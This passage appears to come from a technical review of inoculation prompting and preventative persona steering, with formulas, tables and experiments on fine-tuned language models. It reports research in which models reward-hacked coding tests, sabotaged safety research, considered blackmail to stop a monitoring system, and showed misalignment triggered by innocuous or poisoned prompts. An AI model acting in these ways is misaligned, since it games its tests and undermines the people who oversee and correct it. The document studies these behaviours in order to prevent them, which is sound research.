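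Wichers's group offers a simple formula for the pattern. Let $T_{\text{start}}$ be the level of a trait in the starting model with an ordinary prompt, $T_{\text{prompt}}$ its level in the same model with the inoculation prompt, and $T^{*}$ the level that the training data reward. If training with the prompt reaches $T^{*}$, the level afterwards, with an ordinary prompt again, is:

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{start}} + k\,(T^{*} - T_{\text{prompt}})$$

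The number $k$ is the share of the change that carries over from the inoculation prompt to the ordinary one. Take a trait that starts at 20 on a scale of 100, training data at 80, and $k = 1$:

| Level with the inoculation prompt, before training | Level with an ordinary prompt, after training |
|---|---|
| 20 (the prompt has no effect) | 80 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 |

This follows the same pattern as the ten-example table for auxiliary models. A weak prompt leaves some of the trait in the weights, a matched prompt keeps the trait at its starting level, and a prompt that is too strong pushes it below that level.

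They tested the formula by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on about 1,700 responses that each showed two traits. When playfulness was the wanted trait and brevity the unwanted one, asking for brevity during training kept almost all the playfulness and removed nearly all the brevity. When empathy was wanted and playfulness unwanted, asking for playfulness blocked both traits. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the prompt already produced much of the empathy. The same problem occurs in debiasing when an auxiliary model learns part of the real task. Across 32 combinations of data, prompt and trait, $k$ stayed close to 1 and dropped a little when the changes were large.

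The formula assumes that the prompt's effect stays constant while the weights change. A frozen auxiliary model can't degrade during training, but in early trials on the Python and Reddit tasks, longer training weakened the prompt's protection. Wichers and colleagues suspect that training overrides the model's initial understanding of the prompt, and that mixing in ordinary instruction-following data might preserve that understanding.

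### Traits that a model cannot or will not show

An inoculation prompt absorbs little of a trait if it doesn't bring out that trait in the starting model, which is why Riché and colleagues trained adapters for ciphers and hate speech. The problem also arose in more ordinary cases. In all four of their set-ups with emergent misalignment, the first prompts often failed to make the starting model give harmful advice or show broader misalignment, probably because it refused. They then generated ten rewordings and kept the one that worked best, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." Safety-trained models are apparently more likely to comply when asked to play a role.

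Vague prompts are a related problem. One researcher reports in the joint post's discussion that general instructions such as "get reward by any means possible" worked less well than specific ones, though they would spare developers from having to predict how a model will cheat. The model probably didn't know enough about the training data to work out what cheating would involve, so it didn't cheat at the start and training had to teach it to. Jose found in 2026 that complex traits need specific prompts, which fits this account. The need for specific prompts also limits the method, since a developer who can describe the flaw in detail may be able to fix the data.

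Smaller details of the prompts matter too. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning "malice" almost eliminated misalignment from insecure code, while prompts that only mentioned being "evil" were somewhat less effective. *Shifting the Gradient* drew a prompt at random from a small set for each example and found that smaller sets gave better protection.

### When the model writes its own training data

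All these experiments train on fixed responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An inoculation prompt in this setting changes the data as well as the gradient, because a model with permission to cheat will cheat more often.

As a simplified case, suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it hacks the tests and 0 if it doesn't, and the model hacks with probability $h$. Supervised training on hacked examples increases the logit for hacking with a gradient of $1 - h$. In basic reinforcement learning the average gradient is $h(1 - h)$, because the model can only learn from hacks that it produces.

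| How often the model hacks | Pull in supervised training | Pull in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A prompt that raises the rate of hacking from 1% to 50% halves the training pressure toward hacking in supervised training but makes it 25 times stronger in reinforcement learning. Only a prompt that makes the model hack almost every time removes that pressure.

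Researchers have therefore mostly pursued a more modest goal, which is to keep a model that learns to hack from becoming misaligned in other ways. As Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained on hackable coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When a system prompt framed hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but didn't develop the broader misalignment. Of the remedies the team tried, this one prevented it most reliably.

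Jose and Stastny reproduced the result with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave the model hints about two ways to cheat. The inoculation prompt added that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their misalignment score averaged ten measures, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system. Across five runs, models that learned to hack without the prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that learned to hack with it scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

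The persona calculation explains this better. When the prompt permits a hack, the ordinary assistant would do it too, so rewarding the hack no longer strengthens a malicious persona. Reduced pressure to learn hacking can't explain the result, because the inoculated models also learned to hack.

The evidence is mixed. Golechha and colleagues built a similar environment and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts on their models. Jose and Stastny, who borrowed that study's misalignment tests, used only one model and one environment, so neither result shows how often the method works.

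They also tried to put the permission into the model's weights beforehand, to protect it during later training that its developers don't control. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning. But after the same reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than the models without any protection, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55, and it learned to hack sooner. The learned association did help in Tan's experiment with Alice and Bob, where the prompt that called on it was present throughout the second round of training. Jose and Stastny suggest another difference, which is that their documents had to override an existing link between hacking and misalignment. Documents that tied hacking to a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences,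 did shape what the model learned later.

Some experiments do report a reduction in the hacking itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model has to write an arithmetic expression but can also tamper with the file that checks it. Two Qwen models trained with an inoculation prompt exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time during training and almost never once the prompt was removed. This suggests that the hacking became conditional on the prompt (conditionalisation). *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites Wong and colleagues' finding that protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning is only partial. It also notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

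*Recontextualisation*, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses one prompt to generate responses and another to train on them. In the version that Wichers's group sketches, the model answers an ordinary prompt $x$, and training then updates it as though it had answered the inoculation prompt $x'$. The model is therefore not encouraged to hack while it writes, but the update treats any hack it does produce as following instructions. Tan's group reports that Azarbal's team found this effective against *specification gaming*, another name for exploiting flaws in a scoring rule. One drawback is that standard reinforcement learning assumes that the responses come from the same prompt as the update, and here they don't.

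## Vectors that push activations toward the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompts are hard to adjust precisely, because a developer who wants slightly more of the trait during training has to reword the prompt and test it again. Preventative steering instead adds a vector to the model's activations, and researchers can set the vector's strength to any number. Because they add it at one known place, they can also measure how it changes the training signal there. This measurement is the most direct test so far of whether these methods work by absorption.

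### Computing the vector and adding it

Chen, Arditi and colleagues build a persona vector from the model's own answers. The experiments in *Shifting the Gradient* follow their recipe for an "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model:

1. Ask the model questions that tend to bring out the trait, once under the system prompt "You are an evil assistant" plus a more detailed instruction, and once under "You are a helpful assistant".
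2. Have a second model score every answer for evil from 0 to 100. Keep a pair of answers if the first scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.
3. At each layer, average the activations over the tokens of the evil answers, and do the same for the helpful ones.
4. Subtract the helpful average from the evil average.

This gives one vector per layer. During fine-tuning, the researchers pick a single layer, the 20th of 28, and add that layer's vector to the residual stream at every token:

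$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the persona vector and $\epsilon$ is the strength, usually 2. The researchers train a LoRA adapter with the $\epsilon v$ term in place and remove the term after training.

The method needs a model that will produce the unwanted trait when asked. Qwen3-4B refused nearly all of the 1,000 requests for evil answers, and the vector from its refusals gave no protection. The researchers got a usable vector by running Qwen3-4B on evil answers written by a larger Qwen model.

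Developers can also use a persona vector on a finished model by subtracting it while the model generates text. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* reports that Chen and Arditi recommend steering during fine-tuning instead because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The paper's own results partly support this claim. On three models, with steering strengths from 0 to 3, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within a series of runs. The paper did not measure MMLU accuracy under subtraction, so it doesn't test which method lowers accuracy more. It also applied subtraction only to the original chat models, which had not learned the traits.

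### Protection and its cost

The evil training set has 4,681 examples. In one of them, a user asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the assistant recommends gaslighting and isolating the person. To measure the trait, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 20 open-ended questions and had GPT-4.1-mini score them from 0 to 100.

The original model scored 0. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 91.7, fine-tuning with the vector to 33.3, and fine-tuning with inoculation prompts to 31.6. Each example got one of three inoculation prompts, chosen at random. Two other vectors barely helped. A random vector of the same length as the evil one left the score at 98% of its level after ordinary fine-tuning, and a sycophancy vector left it at 95%.

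The two methods score alike partly because the researchers matched their strengths. To do this, they rewrote every training answer in capitals, a harmless habit, and chose settings that let the model learn roughly half of the habit. The table shows the results at other settings.

| Added during training | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Vector, strength 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2% |
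| Vector, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Vector, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Vector, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Vector, strength 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Ten prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Five prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| One prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Neither method had a setting that nearly eliminated evil while keeping the capitals. The vector looks slightly more selective at weaker settings. At an evil score of about 61, it kept 97% of the capitals, while the prompts kept 82%.

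Absorption alone can't explain why the capitals disappeared. The evil vector comes from answers in ordinary type, so it should account for malice and leave capitals to be learned. The two-weight example for adapters suggests a reason. Training fits the adapter to activations that include the vector, so if the vector is large, what the adapter learns may not work once the vector is removed. This would suppress evil as well as capitals, so some of the protection at high strengths is probably a general failure of learned behavior to carry over.

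The prompts' selectivity depends heavily on the training recipe. *Shifting the Gradient* computed the loss on the user's text as well as the answers, while Tan's recipe uses only the answers. Under Tan's recipe, a model trained on capitalised Spanish text with an instruction to speak Spanish learned 98% as much capitalisation as it would have without the instruction. Under the *Shifting the Gradient* recipe, it learned 35% as much.

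### Prompts lower the loss and strong vectors raise it

If an absorbing term accounts for the trait, the model should predict the training data better when the term is present. The researchers checked this on the model before training it. For each token, they also computed the direction in which a small change to the activation at layer 20 would lower the loss fastest, and took its cosine similarity with the evil vector. Training pushes the activations toward evil when this value is positive and away from it when the value is negative.

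| Added before training | Loss per answer token | Pull along the evil vector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.70 | +0.0122 |
| Evil prompts | 3.36 | +0.0023 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.83 | +0.0145 |
| Evil vector, strength 2 | 3.97 | −0.0214 |
| Random vector, same length | 3.94 | Still positive |

The cosines are small because an activation has thousands of dimensions, and most of the gradient concerns things other than evil, such as which noun comes next. The measurement is also indirect, because training updates the weights and changes activations only through them. The researchers checked it by taking one training step on each of 100 sequences. For every sequence, a step taken with the vector present moved the activations at layer 20 less toward evil than an ordinary step did.

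The evil prompts have the effects that absorption predicts. They raise the typical probability of the correct token from 2.5% (a loss of 3.70) to 3.5% and shrink the pull toward evil to a fifth of its size. With the vector, the typical probability instead falls to 1.9% and the pull reverses.

Weak steering lowers the loss, which reaches its minimum at a strength of 0.75. But the model still scored 63.3 for evil after training at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. Increasing the strength therefore kept improving the protection well beyond the point where it stopped helping the model predict the data.

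### Why the pull reverses where the loss is lowest

The loss and the pull are linked by an equation:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \langle \nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L},\, v\rangle$$

The left side is how fast the loss changes as the strength increases. On the right, $\nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at token $t$, and the angle brackets measure how much of it lies along $v$. The equation is the chain rule. Raising the strength by a small amount moves every activation by that amount along $v$, so the change in the loss is the sum of the changes at each token.

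Suppose a text has two tokens, and the gradient of the loss along $v$ is −0.3 at one and +0.1 at the other. The sum is −0.2, so raising the steering strength by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.02. Training moves against the gradient, so it also pushes the activations toward the trait. If the sum were +0.2, a stronger vector would raise the loss, and training would push the activations away from the trait. The push is zero at the strength where the loss is at its minimum.

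The ten-example calculation has the same property because it adds the auxiliary model's logit to the main model's, just as steering adds the vector to the network's activation.

The researchers confirmed the link on 44 curves, covering two vectors, two datasets and a range of prompts. The summed gradient changed sign within 0.06 of the strength that minimized the loss. Since the equation has to hold, this mostly shows that they measured both sides correctly. The average cosine in the table is only a close substitute for the sum because it weights every token equally, and it changed sign within 0.41 of that strength.

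Adding the evil prompts lowered the vector's best strength from 0.75 to 0.25. The prompts had already supplied most of the evil needed to fit the data, which left little for the vector to add.

### Strong steering as an overconfident auxiliary

At strength 2, the vector is stronger than the value that minimizes the loss. An auxiliary model overshoots in the same way if it gives the label suggested by the cue a probability of 0.99 when the correct figure is 0.9. This overconfidence raises the loss, and the main model compensates by learning to treat the cue as evidence against that label.

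Reversal in the ten-example case requires a counterexample, but every answer in the evil data is evil, so the counterevidence there probably comes from individual words. Even a malicious answer uses mostly ordinary words and is limited in how extreme it is. If the vector pushes the model too far, the model gives too much probability to words that the text doesn't contain.

If this reading is right, the trained model should lean away from the trait once the vector is removed, and its activations do. Compared with the original model, ordinary fine-tuning moved them 5.7 units toward evil at layer 20, fine-tuning with prompts moved them 2.2 units toward it, and fine-tuning with the vector moved them 7.0 units away. The evil score starts at 0 and so can't fall, but the optimism score can. Training on optimistic answers raised it from 77.7 to 88.7, or to 78.5 with inoculation prompts, while training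 on the same answers with the vector lowered it to 67.5.

In a product of experts, the main model's final odds depend on the data and the auxiliary, not on its starting point. If the vector acts as an overconfident auxiliary, it should therefore protect a model that already has the trait about as well as it protects the original model. The researchers took the model that scored 91.7 for evil and continued training it on evil data. With the vector at strength 2, its final score was 61.0 points lower than with ordinary training, and at strength 9 it was 88.4 points lower. At every strength they tested, this reduction was within 2.8 points of the reduction the same vector gave the original model.

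Prompts barely helped the model that was already evil: no set of one to ten prompts lowered its score by more than 1.6 points. From a milder starting score of 34.3, single prompts lowered the score by 8.7 points on average, and ordinary continued training achieved about half that reduction. The vector brought the score down to 2.1. Once a model has the trait, it already predicts evil data well, so a prompt can do little to make the data more expected. A vector still creates training pressure against the trait because it pushes the model past the level of evil in the data.

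The evil score also changed differently over the course of training. With prompts, it rose gradually, which is consistent with the prompts only slowing the learning. With the vector, it jumped early and then levelled off, which suggests that the weights had reached a balance against the vector. The opposing pull faded from −0.0226 to −0.0040 as the weights adjusted.

Two results fit this reading badly. A random vector raised the loss almost as much as the evil vector did, so most of the increase at strength 2 comes from general disruption rather than an excess of evil. The model also still learned a good deal of evil at that strength, ending at 33.3, even though the pull along the evil direction opposed the trait from the start, so it must have learned the trait by some other route as well.

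### Removing part of the gradient

To find out how much the direction matters, the researchers edited the gradient during one pass through the evil data. At every layer and token, they either removed the component along the evil vector or forced it to point toward or away from evil. The table gives the evil score after training.

| Added during training | Gradient unedited | Component removed | Forced away from evil | Forced toward evil |
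|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 89.6 | 0.5 | 96.1 |
| Vector, strength 2 | 23.6 | 43.2 | 0.4 | 91.5 |
| Three prompts | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 90.7 |

Forcing the component toward evil produced a score of 97.7 even on harmless training data, while forcing a random direction had no comparable effect. The sign of the forced component therefore affects whether the model acquires the trait.

But removing the component along this direction barely changed ordinary training. The prompts also reduce the pull along this direction to roughly zero, so that reduction evidently isn't what makes them work. They protected just as well after the component was removed. Their protection may come from the lower loss, which weakens the gradient in every direction, or from the model tying the trait to the prompt.

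Removal weakened the vector's protection, but about 70% of the reduction in the evil score remained. The overconfident-auxiliary account explains the part that was lost, but the rest has no established explanation. The vector also changes the gradient in other directions, because every later layer processes a shifted activation. One direction accounted for 65% of the change in the gradient, but at most about 8% of the total change lay along the evil vector.

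These edits are crude and can make the model incoherent. Forcing the gradient toward evil cut the score for coherent writing from 89 to 31, and forcing it away from evil for three passes reduced the model to gibberish, as did ordinary steering at a strength of 100. Another difference from a product of experts is that a deep network can compensate for a vector only within limits, while the main model in a product of experts can cancel any amount of overconfidence by shifting its logits.

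### Where steering falls short

The researchers repeated the main measurements on other traits in the same model and on evil in three other models. They again matched the strength of the two methods in each row where the capitals test allowed it. The last column shows how far the vector shifted the pull before training, and negative numbers mean a shift away from the trait.

| Trait and model | Ordinary training | With vector | With prompts | Shift from vector |
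|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 32.8 | 31.6 | −0.034 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 | −0.022 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 | −0.053 |
| Pirate speech, Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.075 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.029 |
| Optimism, Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7 | 67.5 | 78.5 | −0.039 |
| Evil, Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 | −0.042 |
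| Evil, Qwen2.5-14B | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 | −0.036 |
| Evil, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 | −0.068 |

The vector shifted the pull against the trait in every row, but the size of the shift was a poor indicator of the protection. Hallucination, the confident invention of facts, had one of the largest shifts and the weakest protection, even at strength 9. In Qwen3-4B, the pull along the hallucination vector was already negative without steering. That model's hallucination score was 98.5 with the vector, compared with 99.2 after ordinary training and 56.3 with prompts. The audit also found hallucination hard to suppress, with scores of 70% or more on all three models at strength 3.

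The pull was more useful for predicting which vectors would work against which traits. Before training, the evil vector at strength 5 made the pull strongly negative along both the evil and sycophancy directions. The sycophancy vector made it strongly negative along its own direction but left it positive along the evil one. After training, the evil vector at strength 5 lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, whereas the sycophancy vector at the same strength lowered evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. Measuring the pull before training resembles testing an auxiliary model on counterexamples before using it, and takes about as little compute.

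Absorption doesn't easily explain the prompt's effect on Qwen3-4B. The model refused to act evil when asked, and the prompt lowered its loss on the evil data by only 0.08, yet training with the prompt held the evil score to 2.2. In Qwen2.5-14B, a set of ten prompts lowered the loss by 0.63 but left the score at 64.1. Qwen3-4B may have learned to be evil only when the prompt was present, which is easy to learn when the prompt is always the same.

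### Does the vector explain the trait away?

Bhalla and colleagues describe both steering and prompting as explaining the trait away. If that means making the training data less surprising, the loss measurements support this account for prompts but contradict it for vectors at the steering strengths that best protect against the trait.

Their formula, which has a separate factor for each rewarded concept, allows for a vector that is too strong. If fitting the data requires flattery at strength $a$ and the vector supplies strength $b$, the weights have to supply $a - b$, which is negative when $b > a$. Bhalla and colleagues say something similar about reward shaping, in which researchers subtract a concept's score from the reward. If the subtracted score is weighted heavily enough, reward shaping can alter a behaviour by more than the data alone would. On this reading, explaining away includes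 overshooting, and a rise in the loss is no objection to it.

The experiments used preference training, where a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. Altering 5% of the training data taught Llama 3.1 8B odd habits, including a fondness for goblins, which turned up in half of its answers to one set of test questions. Steering, inoculation prompts and reward shaping all reduced the planted habits substantially.

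Results on unaltered data were weaker. The public preference dataset they used also teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement here, and they dropped it. Steering on the preferred responses, intended to strengthen refusals, worked poorly, and the refusal vector had less effect on the trained model than on the original. They suggest that the model had "an incentive to fight the intervention". Steering toward refusal worked better on the rejected responses, where the data were teaching the model not to refuse.

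The layers before the vector can learn to cancel it, which leaves the finished model leaning away from the trait. The later layers can instead learn to ignore the vector, so that it stops absorbing the trait and the model learns the trait itself. The activations in the evil experiment show that at least some cancelling happened there. The network can only cancel a frozen auxiliary model joined at the output, because no layers come after it.

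The formula's independence assumption also failed, as expected. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, most methods also changed others, such as tables and emojis. A vector for one habit seems to include a broader style direction.

### Steering and prompting compared on other tasks

Researchers also compared the two methods in 2026 on sycophancy in arithmetic, on models that learned to give obviously false answers or to cheat on tests, and on maths answers in several languages. Steering suppressed the unwanted trait at least as well as prompting. Subtracting a Spanish vector during training made the model learn more Spanish, but instructing it never to speak Spanish did not. Adding one language's vector and subtracting another's gave finer control than a combined instruction.

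In the arithmetic task, a vector built from prompts about the task removed nearly all the sycophancy, while one built from more general prompts did worse than inoculation prompting.

The benchmark also tested whether the inoculation prompt still triggered the trait when it was put back at test time. In this test, steered models generally showed less of the trait than models trained with the prompt. On the cheating data the two were about equal, though few models of either kind misbehaved.

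A commenter objected that the results on emergent misalignment were too small to rank the methods. Without protection, only 1.4% of answers were misaligned in the cheating experiment and 2.6% in the one with false answers. The test used eight questions, and sampling more answers to each doesn't make up for having so few questions. The comparison of triggers is also flawed, because a model that has become worse at following instructions responds less to a prompt that asks for the trait. The language and arithmetic results don't depend on those eight questions, so they are stronger evidence for steering.

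### Side effects on refusals

The audit tested whether steering changes how Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B handle harmful requests, which MMLU accuracy doesn't measure. It used HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which measure how often or how fully a model complies with harmful requests, and also measured compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

Fine-tuning on hallucination data badly weakened the models' refusals, and adding the hallucination vector during training largely prevented this. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that succeeded.

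| Model | Hallucination data, no vector | Hallucination data, vector at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Most of this change came at strengths of 1.25 or less, where the hallucination score was still above 96%. The vector did more to preserve refusals than to prevent hallucination. One possible reason is that the prompts used to build it tell the model never to admit that it doesn't know. The vector may therefore push the model away from declining in general, so that the model learns less of this tendency from fine-tuning. The audit says only that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. Unsafe compliance on XSTest improved less, levelling off at 25% to 30% on Qwen2.5-7B and 37% to 43% on Qwen2.5-14B.

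The sycophancy vector produced smaller changes, and they were inconsistent across tests. On Llama, HarmBench attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time without the vector and 11.9% at strength 3, while compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench success rate started and ended at 48%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run with no confidence interval, so the small differences on Llama could be noise. The drops under the hallucination vector are probably not noise, because they are large and consistent across the three models.

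## What stays in the weights after the prompt or vector is removed

When researchers discard a frozen auxiliary model, they also discard everything it learned about the shortcut. An inoculation prompt acts through the weights that researchers keep, so those weights can learn to show the trait only when something like the prompt is present. Because of this conditionalisation, a low trait score could mean either that the model learned little of the trait or that it learned the trait for a context the test leaves out.

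The formula from Wichers's group allows for both absorption and conditionalisation. Absorption closes the gap between the behaviour the data reward and the behaviour the prompt already elicits, while conditionalisation lowers $k$, the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

Suppose a trait's logit starts at −4 (a probability of 2%) and fitting the training data requires +4 (98%). Training can raise the logit through a general shift, which applies everywhere, or through a shift that applies only when the training prompt is present. If every example includes the prompt, both shifts receive the same gradient, so with equal step sizes each supplies half of the change. An irrelevant prompt doesn't raise the logit, so training must add 8, or 4 through each shift, and the logit without the prompt ends at 0. An inoculation prompt that already raises the logit to +3 leaves training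 to add only 1, or 0.5 through each shift, so the logit without the prompt ends at −3.5. A wanted trait that the prompt doesn't mention starts at −4 with either prompt.

| Prompt on every training example | Unwanted trait, prompt removed | Wanted trait, prompt removed | Unwanted trait, prompt put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% | – |
| Irrelevant sentence | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| Inoculation prompt | 3% | 50% | 98% |

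The numbers are invented, and a real network needn't split the change evenly, but the calculation suggests that conditionalisation is a likely cause when an irrelevant prompt suppresses a trait or an inoculation prompt suppresses a wanted one. Putting the inoculation prompt back is a poor test for this, because in this example the starting model already showed the trait 95% of the time with that prompt. Prompts that don't elicit the trait in the starting model are more informative.

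### Inoculated models under other prompts

Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the prompt about a malicious, evil assistant, then tested them with several system prompts. The models stayed aligned with no system prompt and with one describing a helpful, honest assistant. Prompts that called the assistant evil brought the misalignment back. Prompts saying that the model writes insecure code, or even secure code, also brought it back to some degree. They suggest that inoculated models might learn to show the trait only when a contextual trigger is present.

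In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models in the same way and tested them under harmless system prompts, such as ones asking for honesty or truth-seeking. The models showed substantial misalignment under these prompts, and especially high rates under a prompt encouraging political incorrectness. The same prompts caused no misalignment in the controls, which were the original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code, so the inoculated training must have caused the response.

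The other main test mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 that carried a distinctive formatting instruction and had assistant answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question included that instruction. The inoculation prompt, a request for an unexpected character in roleplay, suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs. But restoring the prompt after training produced the persona nearly 100% of the time, far more often than ordinary fine-tuning did.

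Prompts that shared a few words with the inoculation prompt, or gave the opposite instruction, also brought the persona back. The results varied greatly between runs. One harmless prompt had no effect in some models and produced the persona 90% of the time in others. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only close variants of it brought the persona back. Two inoculation prompts are too few to say which result is typical.

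Dubiński and colleagues also retested Betley's educational control, in which users give a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code. GPT-4.1 models trained on these data looked aligned on the standard questions, but they gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar educational framing. That framing barely changed the GPT-4o models, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time. The innocent explanation therefore reduced broad misalignment but did not always prevent it.

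Other remedies also leave triggers. GPT-4o models trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like template. By this measure, mixing in good data is not a safe alternative to inoculation.

If triggers come from whatever the inoculation prompt fails to absorb, they should weaken when the training answers are less surprising to the model. The team tested something close to this by having GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then training it on those answers with the same prompt. Under the exact inoculation prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for a model trained on another model's wrong answers. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered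 any misalignment. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Across five datasets, however, conditional misalignment rose with the loss on the training data, as the calculation above predicts.

Including the model's written reasoning in the training data also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the exact prompt was 18.4% after training without reasoning and 3.1% after training with it. It was 6.3% when the team deleted the reasoning but kept the empty markers around it, so the format evidently matters too. In MacDiarmid's reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own responses and reasoned before answering, which may help explain why inoculation worked well there.

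Varying the wording of the training prompt doesn't always eliminate triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained a model on risky advice with several system prompts built around an invented token. The test prompts left the token out and used related everyday words, such as "quarantine" and "sandbox". On questions unlike the training data, these words raised the misalignment rate from 17% to 27–37%. Before the risky-advice training, the rate was 2% with or without them.

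### Predicting which prompts act as triggers

A prompt about secure code can trigger misalignment, so a prompt's wording alone is a poor guide to whether it will do so. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared wording with the model's internal activations as predictors. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of harmful advice with the malicious-assistant prompt. In a separate experiment, they trained models on capitalised answers in languages other than English and inoculated against the capitalisation.

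For each test prompt, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations at the last token before the model's answer and the average activations on the inoculated training examples. They correlated this with how often the prompt brought the trait back. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the measure ranks the prompts exactly by how often they brought the trait back.

| Trait and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of the prompts' text |
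|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The text measure came from a separate model that scores how close two sentences are in meaning. The measure failed completely for capitals, perhaps because an instruction to avoid capitals is close in meaning to an instruction to use them.

These correlations mix the effect of training with the effect each prompt would have on any model. Kwon and colleagues used the raw rate of the trait under each prompt, and their test set includes open requests for bad behaviour. Such requests put any model in a similar state to the inoculation prompt and would get some bad answers even from a model that had never seen the harmful data. Subtracting each prompt's effect on the original model, as Riché and colleagues suggested for their adapters, would show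 how well activations predict what training added. Kwon and colleagues call their results correlational, and they didn't alter the activations to see whether the trait went away.

### Prompts that have nothing to do with the trait

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated seven experiments from the two original papers on inoculation prompting, one of which they had co-written with Tan. They added irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus, and replaced the single inoculation prompt with up to several thousand rewordings so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed sentence. In the insecure-code and medical experiments, the "wanted" trait is the narrow behaviour in the data.

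| Training data | Did irrelevant prompts suppress traits? | Did the inoculation prompt also suppress the wanted trait? | What did rewording do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strongly | Strongly | Restored most of the wanted trait and a little of the unwanted one |
| Capitalised Spanish | No | Strongly | Restored both traits |
| Bad medical advice | Moderately | Strongly | Restored most of the wanted trait and most of the misalignment |
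| Insecure code | Moderately | Strongly | Removed the protection against misalignment |
| Harmless reward hacks | Moderately | Strongly | Removed most of the protection |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Moderately | Moderately | Inconclusive |

The seventh experiment, on hard-coded Python tests, was inconclusive throughout. In the others, conditionalisation seems to account for a substantial part of the effect, though how much varies with the data. Even with neutral prompts, models trained under Qwen's default system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant" were less misaligned than models trained and tested with the same prompt.

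The rewording results are the hardest to interpret. When a wanted trait comes back, the model had probably tied it to the fixed prompt. But when the unwanted trait comes back, that doesn't prove the original protection was all conditionalisation, because a model may also be slower to learn what thousands of different sentences have in common. Riché and Warncke make this point themselves. They think inoculation works through a quick, selective kind of conditionalisation, in which the model ties the unwanted trait to the prompt more readily than the wanted one, leaving little training pressure to learn the unwanted trait in general.

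Some prompts work for a less useful reason. If a prompt asks for everything in the training answers, such as harmful medical advice when all the answers give harmful medical advice, the model has almost nothing left to learn.

Their experiments used one random seed per result. They say that when inoculation works well, most of the effect comes from genuine inoculation rather than conditionalisation.

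### Why the controls disagree

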